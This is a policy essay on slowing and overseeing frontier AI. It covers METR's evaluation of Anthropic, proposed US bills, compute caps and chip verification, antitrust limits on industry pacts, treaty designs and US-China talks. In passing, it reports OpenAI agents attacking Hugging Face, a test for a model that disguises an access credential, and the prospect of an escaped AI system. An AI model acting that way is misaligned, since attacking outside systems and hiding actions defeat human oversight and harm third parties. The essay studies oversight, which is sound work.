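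METR published two assessments on 5 November that drew on Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. An evaluator with deep access had publicly questioned the company's judgement, which is good evidence that the arrangement provides real scrutiny. However, the review appeared 113 days after the date it assessed, longer than the 63 days between the launches of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

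The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions freely, disclose the removals, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

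Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This is a good reason, because publishing methods for faster AI research would speed up the race. But METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on persuading people outside the company, who can't check the evidence. A government inspector could read the same confidential information and act on it without publishing anything.

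Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker ones to using it as a source of information, since it did report an unwelcome finding.

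The table compares the arrangements now in place. The scores are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Early access | Expert staff | Standard | Power to stop | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | On request | Some | Partly written | In Europe | Yes |
| California and New York laws | Reports only | No state testers | The company's own | No | Yes |
| CAISI tests and the June order | Before release | Yes | None binding | No | Yes |
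| White House Accord | The company decides | The company hires them | The company's own | No | Weak |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, but only six people | Partly the company's own | No | Partial |

### Amodei's five principles

The legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November would fill most of these gaps for companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
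2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
5. The government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

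The waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement. With a 90-day wait, a company that finishes a stronger model every 63 days would always do its capability research with a model one or two generations older than its newest. With a 14-day wait, it could use its newest model more than three-quarters of the time.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Safety and security staff may use a new model during the wait, which gives them a short head start. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of a technology industry newsletter, reports that the company has also postponed the main training run of its next model from November until at least January. Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working in the meantime. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, AI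 research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later, than without the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer almost too small to discuss. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days. Waiting 90 days for each would add up to almost a year and a half if the waits followed one another, but much less if companies carried on with older models.

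Blocking models at capability thresholds requires a standard that nobody has yet. VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day as Amodei, asking that laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Such proof would be a safety case, which is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. But two competent reviewers could read the same safety case and disagree. Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable with current risk assessment. He would still give the government the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

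Lifland's preferred way to slow development is a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. An inspector can measure how many chips a company is using without having to judge how dangerous the result will be. But a cap also slows harmless research, and companies could partly escape it by learning to do more with each chip.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

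| Bill | Who would test models | What a developer would have to satisfy | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |

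The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to meeting all five needs. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop a model, which could include compute. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

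Congressional proposals on overriding state AI laws have changed substantially in six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that when Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July, its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's December version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally backed it. The SAFE AI Act, with one Republican supporter, is the only bipartisan bill of the three.

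### Who would benefit from the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Sacks made this accusation against Amodei's November plan. In September, he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, rather than an approval system, to discipline the companies.

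The suspicion is reasonable, because rules that require what Anthropic already does would burden it little. Anthropic's conduct also lends the suspicion some support. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

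But Hashim objects to a bill that would require too little of Anthropic, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint about an approval system that could burden Anthropic's competitors. The November plan addresses Hashim's objection better than the October draft did. In it, Amodei says federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. He may have changed his mind, or he may have asked for more because Democrats had won control of Congress in between and more seemed possible.

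The details of the waiting period also count against Sacks's charge. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law with the same wording would slow the leader and give its rivals time to catch up, so a leader trying to protect its position wouldn't want it. Sacks's charge fits testing and security rules better, because they burden small companies most.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability must stay but says it isn't enough by itself, because companies' incentives don't match the public's. Liability also can't cover harms too large for any company to pay for.

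In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to company-led pacing on different grounds. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires banks to admit supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He expects embedded evaluators without that legal backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent, because they would either earn salaries like those of Anthropic's staff, from funders with a stake in the company, or earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there.

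Karpf wrote this in September, when Anthropic was offering only a voluntary arrangement. Amodei's November plan would make evaluators compulsory and let the government act on what they find, which answers much of the enforcement objection. The plan doesn't solve the problem of pay. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would face the same temptation to join the companies they inspect, unless Congress paid them unusually well or made them wait before taking those jobs.

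### Comparing the clocks

In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Some institutions have moved faster than this comparison suggests. The table shows the time between each decision and the start of the resulting arrangement.

| Arrangement | Decision | Start | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
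| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 12 months |
| METR's access to Anthropic | September 2026 | October 2026 | About a month |
| Auditors under the Accord | September 2026 | Due by 31 December 2026 | 3 months |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | Not passed | After passage | Almost immediate |
| SAFE AI Act, most other measures | Not passed | After passage | 18 months |

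These figures leave out the time legislators need to agree. The EU took more than three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in Congress by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Voluntary arrangements begin sooner, but a company can end them just as quickly.

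A developer that launched a new model every 63 days would launch eight more in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. The 63-day interval comes from a single pair of models, but forecasts from the AI Futures Project give a broader reason to think 18 months is too long. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the one who expected the AI researcher soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

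METR's work at Anthropic was the main reason for the change. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Under their model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

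The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. By the same arithmetic, AI's contribution would lie between 1.2 and 2.4. Outsiders can't examine most of the key evidence, and a forecast that moved so far in three months could move back. Still, the group also tried several simpler methods, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

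If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, which would be extraordinarily fast, most of its measures would start in July 2028, around the latest date those methods give for the superhuman AI researcher. The evaluators and standards would be working before that system arrives only if the forecasts are too early by a year or more, or if something else slows the companies down first.

### What can be built before the systems exist

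The institutions that take longest to build often depend least on knowing what future AI will do. Congress can create a regulator, fund its staff and give it the right to enter companies before anyone knows which danger will matter most. The same is true of secure rooms for reading company data, channels for reporting incidents and methods of counting chips. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build this capacity now, because if they wait until the dangers are clear, they may not have time to prepare.

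Some regulatory delays have nothing to do with new technology. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that a 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count. Existing agencies could act sooner than a new one. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could enforce its present rules on AI companies much more aggressively.

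Tests for particular faults are harder to prepare. OpenAI could not have written its test for a model that disguises an access credential until it had seen, or at least imagined, a model doing this. Capability thresholds have the same problem, because a threshold that looked strict in 2023 might be trivial now. A law can avoid this problem by specifying who sets the tests and how quickly they must update them, without specifying the tests themselves. The SAFE AI Act does part of this by letting CAISI set the limits on growth.

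The same bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures, including the safety standards, would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, one official could halt a model without agreed standards for judging it. In the proposal Lifland quotes, Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secretive decisions, and the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June is a good argument for one. Still, an imperfect power to stop a dangerous model would be better than none while the standards were being written. Congress could shorten the gap by introducing the embedded evaluators first, since Anthropic needed only about a month to give METR access.

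## What would an agreement among rivals to slow down need?

Congress could make every American developer slow down, but it has no authority over developers in China. Until it acts, American companies could only hold each other back by agreement. Whether the rivals are companies or countries, an agreement to slow down needs at least five things:

1. A quantity to limit, such as computing power.
2. A way for each party to check that the others are keeping to the limit.
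3. A response to cheating that costs the cheater more than it gains.
4. A rule for ending the limit.
5. Enough members that nobody outside the agreement can take the lead.

### What to limit

Training compute is the easiest quantity to define, because a developer can calculate it before a run starts. But a fixed cap gets weaker as developers find better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years. It would have to fall to about a third if the halving time were 14 months, and to about a twenty-eighth if it were five.

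A training cap also misses improvements that developers make after training, such as letting a model reason for longer. And it does little to stop distillation, which needs much less compute.

A cap on research compute would slow the search for better algorithms, so it should stay useful for longer. But developers can learn to get more from each experiment, and they can disguise research as something else. AI agents that do research run on the same chips as agents that serve customers, so an inspector has to know what the agents are working on to tell them apart.

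A minimum time between models would be easy to check, but it wouldn't limit how much better each model is. A company could save up several improvements for one model, or argue that a new version was only an update.

A limit on assessed risk comes closest to what people care about, and it doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. But assessors can miss dangers they have never seen, and rivals would have to accept one another's results.

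| Limit | How easy it is to check | What it misses as algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly easy for large runs | Equally capable models that need less compute |
| Research compute | Harder | More progress from each experiment |
| Time between models | Easy for public releases | Larger steps, and versions used only internally |
| Assessed risk | Only with expert access | Dangers that existing tests don't cover |

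A cap on compute is probably the best routine limit, because inspectors can count chips. Experts would have to lower the cap regularly as algorithms improved, and alarming test results could trigger a tighter one.

Amodei ranks possible international limits on AI by how hard they would be to negotiate, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. He thinks an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

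The comparison is a good reason to think both sides could accept a speed limit, since neither would have to give up its position. It gives less reason to think the limit could be enforced, because missile inspectors had objects to count. Even with inside access, METR could say only that Anthropic was probably progressing at between 1.3 and 3 times its historical pace, so an inspector using the same methods couldn't tell whether a laboratory was obeying a limit of twice its historical pace.

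### Checking chips and data centres

Embedded evaluators can do much of the checking when an agreement is between companies in one country. But governments are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors work inside their leading laboratories, so most proposals for agreements between states start with checks on hardware.

Each country would first declare its advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors would compare the list with manufacturers' sales records. This is practical for new chips because very few factories can make them, but harder for chips already sold, particularly smuggled ones.

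Inspectors would then look for sites missing from the list. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type common in 2024, draws roughly 140 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from above. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to track large American data centres. The method works much less well for small sites or chips inside ordinary buildings.

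A chip can also help to verify its location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind for its customers. Location checks would help to catch smuggling, but they don't show what a chip is doing.

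*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check that too. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to confirm that the record leads to the snapshot. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of a country's chips were doing forbidden work, checking 300 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time. But this works only if inspectors can sample from all the chips, and they can't sample any that the country hasn't declared.

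No two rival countries have used a system for verifying an agreement on AI. Inspectors would have to repeat parts of a training run without learning a company's methods, and both countries would have to trust the equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through interviews and whistleblower protections. Baker and colleagues think the layers could eventually be enough for states to verify rules on large-scale AI, but say that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested.

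Governments could therefore start soon with declarations, satellite searches and visits to large sites. These measures would support a rough cap on the number of chips, but a rule about how the chips may be used would have to wait for better tools.

### Cheating, ending and membership

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion by secretly breaking a limit, and inspectors would catch it a quarter of the time. A fine would deter the company only if it were larger than $4 billion. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect the company's decision.

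Nobody can reliably fine a country, so the main penalty for cheating is that the other members stop complying too. That threat works only if they discover the cheating early enough to respond. If a secret project needs six months to produce a dangerous lead and inspectors need five to find it, the others have one month left. A strict limit gives them more time, because a cheater who starts with less advanced AI takes longer to become dangerous. Members would also want milder responses, such as extra inspections or a halt to chip sales, since few governments would abandon a useful treaty over a small or disputed violation.

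The rule for ending the limit could also lead to cheating. If the limit ends on a fixed date, members may stockpile chips and start racing that day, whether or not anyone has made AI safer. If it ends only when everyone agrees that AI is safe, a country that is behind can refuse to agree so that it has time to catch up. As a compromise, members could raise the limit in steps, each after an independent panel had confirmed the agreed safety results. The whole agreement would lapse unless members renewed it.

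The agreement has to include anyone who could take the lead while the others wait. For a limit on frontier AI, that means at least the United States and China. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also matter, because their companies make advanced chips, the memory those chips need or chipmaking machines. If all of these countries took part, most others would struggle to build a competing frontier project.

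Rivals with unequal computing power must also both be able to accept the limit. Suppose one country has ten times as much computing power as the other. If both cut their use by half, the weaker country still has a tenth as much as the stronger one. If both accept the weaker country's level, the stronger one gives up 90% of its capacity. American negotiators would prefer equal percentage cuts and Chinese negotiators would prefer an equal cap, even if both wanted to slow down.

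### The July letter and Amodei's September plan

Employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Sam Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

The letter asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories want verification and institutions to exist before anyone needs them. By early August, 1,324 people had signed the letter, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever (Willison, 2026).

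Some state legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they wanted the companies to act sooner. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published on 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), who sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California, called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The laboratories would negotiate it, and third parties would verify it. The legislators left the companies to decide the limit, the penalties and how the agreement would end.

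Amodei published his own plan nine days later. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, and work out how to verify them.

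Rivals supported the plan within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details still needed work.

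Of the five requirements, the plan is strongest on verification. It leaves the limit for later negotiation, and Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. The chief executives made progress by agreeing on the direction, but none of them named a speed at which his company would stop accelerating if the others did too.

### Why a private pact may be illegal

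Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main US obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, regardless of justification. A pact between competitors to produce less is a standard example.

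Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause looks very much like an anticompetitive agreement, because rival companies would be promising one another not to develop or sell certain products. Felstead applies competition law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

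| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| The companies promise one another to pause | High |
| A law requires all of them to pause | Very low |

Written commitments, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties would help make a pause work, but they are also evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to challenge in court. A loose understanding would carry less legal risk for the companies, but nobody could enforce it.

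A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks AI might be different, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. But a company that relied on that argument could face triple damages and years of litigation, including lawsuits from customers and state attorneys general. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason the companies don't collaborate more.

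Informal encouragement from officials doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had tacitly approved it. A state can protect companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly authorises their conduct and actively supervises it, and the legislators' joint statement did neither. But companies may lobby together for a law that restricts them all, which is one advantage of addressing a letter to the government.

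Congress could solve the antitrust problem by making the slowdown compulsory, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. A smaller step would be official guidance on when regulators would judge a safety agreement under the rule of reason, an idea from an earlier Lawfare article by Felstead. On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on collaboration between competitors, according to the Mercatus Center. Guidance would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

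Critics suspect the companies want more freedom than safety requires. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Altman said OpenAI didn't need an exemption to begin working on safety. He is right about work a company does alone, such as testing its models or admitting evaluators, but an agreement on speed needs legal protection. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions to stop companies using it as cover for ordinary collusion. For example, a government official could attend every meeting, and the companies could discuss safety thresholds but not prices or customers.

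### A treaty, a long delay and a threat

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted the most detailed treaty to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, and monitor runs above 10²². Members would register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

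An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold. Someone cheating with an unregistered cluster of that size would therefore make very slow progress. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, so that better algorithms don't undermine the limit.

The research ban is the treaty's weakest part. Inspectors can count chips, but a new algorithm can fit in a notebook, so a government that tried to suppress one would have to watch scientists closely. The limits on hardware are also strict enough to affect universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. On paper, the treaty meets more of the five requirements than any current diplomatic initiative, but its strictness makes it hard to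 get enough countries to join.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would require reviewers to accept a developer's safety case before the developer could go further. The plan has a clearer way to end than a ban that lasts until scientists reach a consensus, because each accepted safety case allows some progress.

The main objection is again the lack of an agreed standard for judging safety cases. This would matter even more between rival countries, since each would have reasons to approve its own systems and reject the other's. The delay would also have to hold through 14 years of research that reduces the compute needed for training. Even if a slowdown stretched the time it takes to halve that compute from eight months to two years, a developer in 2040 could get the same result with less than a hundredth of the compute needed at the start. Chip limits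 that were easy to enforce in 2027 might then have to cover much smaller machines.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on threats instead of an agreement. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by striking its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments build data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

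Deterrence doesn't need a treaty or a court, and spies can do some of the verification. The main objection, made in a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is that a winner-takes-all prize rewards launching an unsafe system first. Tan's "suicide region" follows the same reasoning. Suppose a country gains 10 by winning and loses 2 if its attempt is sabotaged. It should then race unless it expects sabotage to succeed more than 83% of the time. If it gains 100 by winning, the threshold rises to 98%. The objection therefore depends on how reliable sabotage is, and sabotage has to be more reliable to deter a country that sees a larger prize.

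Threatening sabotage is also dangerous because rivals can misread each other. Spies might mistake an ordinary product for a bid for dominance, or miss a real bid. Unless rivals agree on which activities would provoke sabotage, the threat could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Clear limits and some inspection would make the threat safer, but they are also much of what a treaty provides.

### Where diplomacy stands

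The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching announcements from the White House and China's State Council. The American version refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement gave few details. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit either country's AI development.

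Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule covers how armies use AI, and it would be very hard to check from outside, because a person who approves an AI's decision in two seconds is technically involved.

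Other governments have tried to write broader principles. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

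Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His office said Britain will promote it during its 2027 G20 presidency (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026).

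| Initiative | Limit on development | Verification | Response to cheating | Rule for ending | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | None | None | None | Not needed | The two that matter most |
| Paris Call | None | Some outside testing | None | None | Six countries and ten companies |
| UN request | Not yet specified | Independent oversight proposed | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Potentially every country |
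| Manchester Compact | Human control, not yet defined | Independent checks proposed | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Potentially the G20, including the US and China |

None of the four sets a limit on compute, time or assessed risk. The Paris Call has the most definite commitments but lacks the most important members. The US-China channel includes them but commits them only to talk. The outside tests and shared incident alerts could still help prepare for a stronger agreement by showing negotiators what to limit and giving the two countries practice in exchanging sensitive information.

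The United States is now publicly more reluctant than China to reach an agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. China risks little by taking this position, since a slowdown would give Chinese laboratories time to catch up.

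US chip controls make the bargaining harder. Three days before the meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Amodei wants the United States to pursue safety talks with China while keeping its export controls. The two aims are compatible if the talks concern hotlines or biological weapons, but in talks about limiting compute, China would have good reason to ask for more chips in return for accepting inspectors. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne, with tariffs and a trade truce still to settle.
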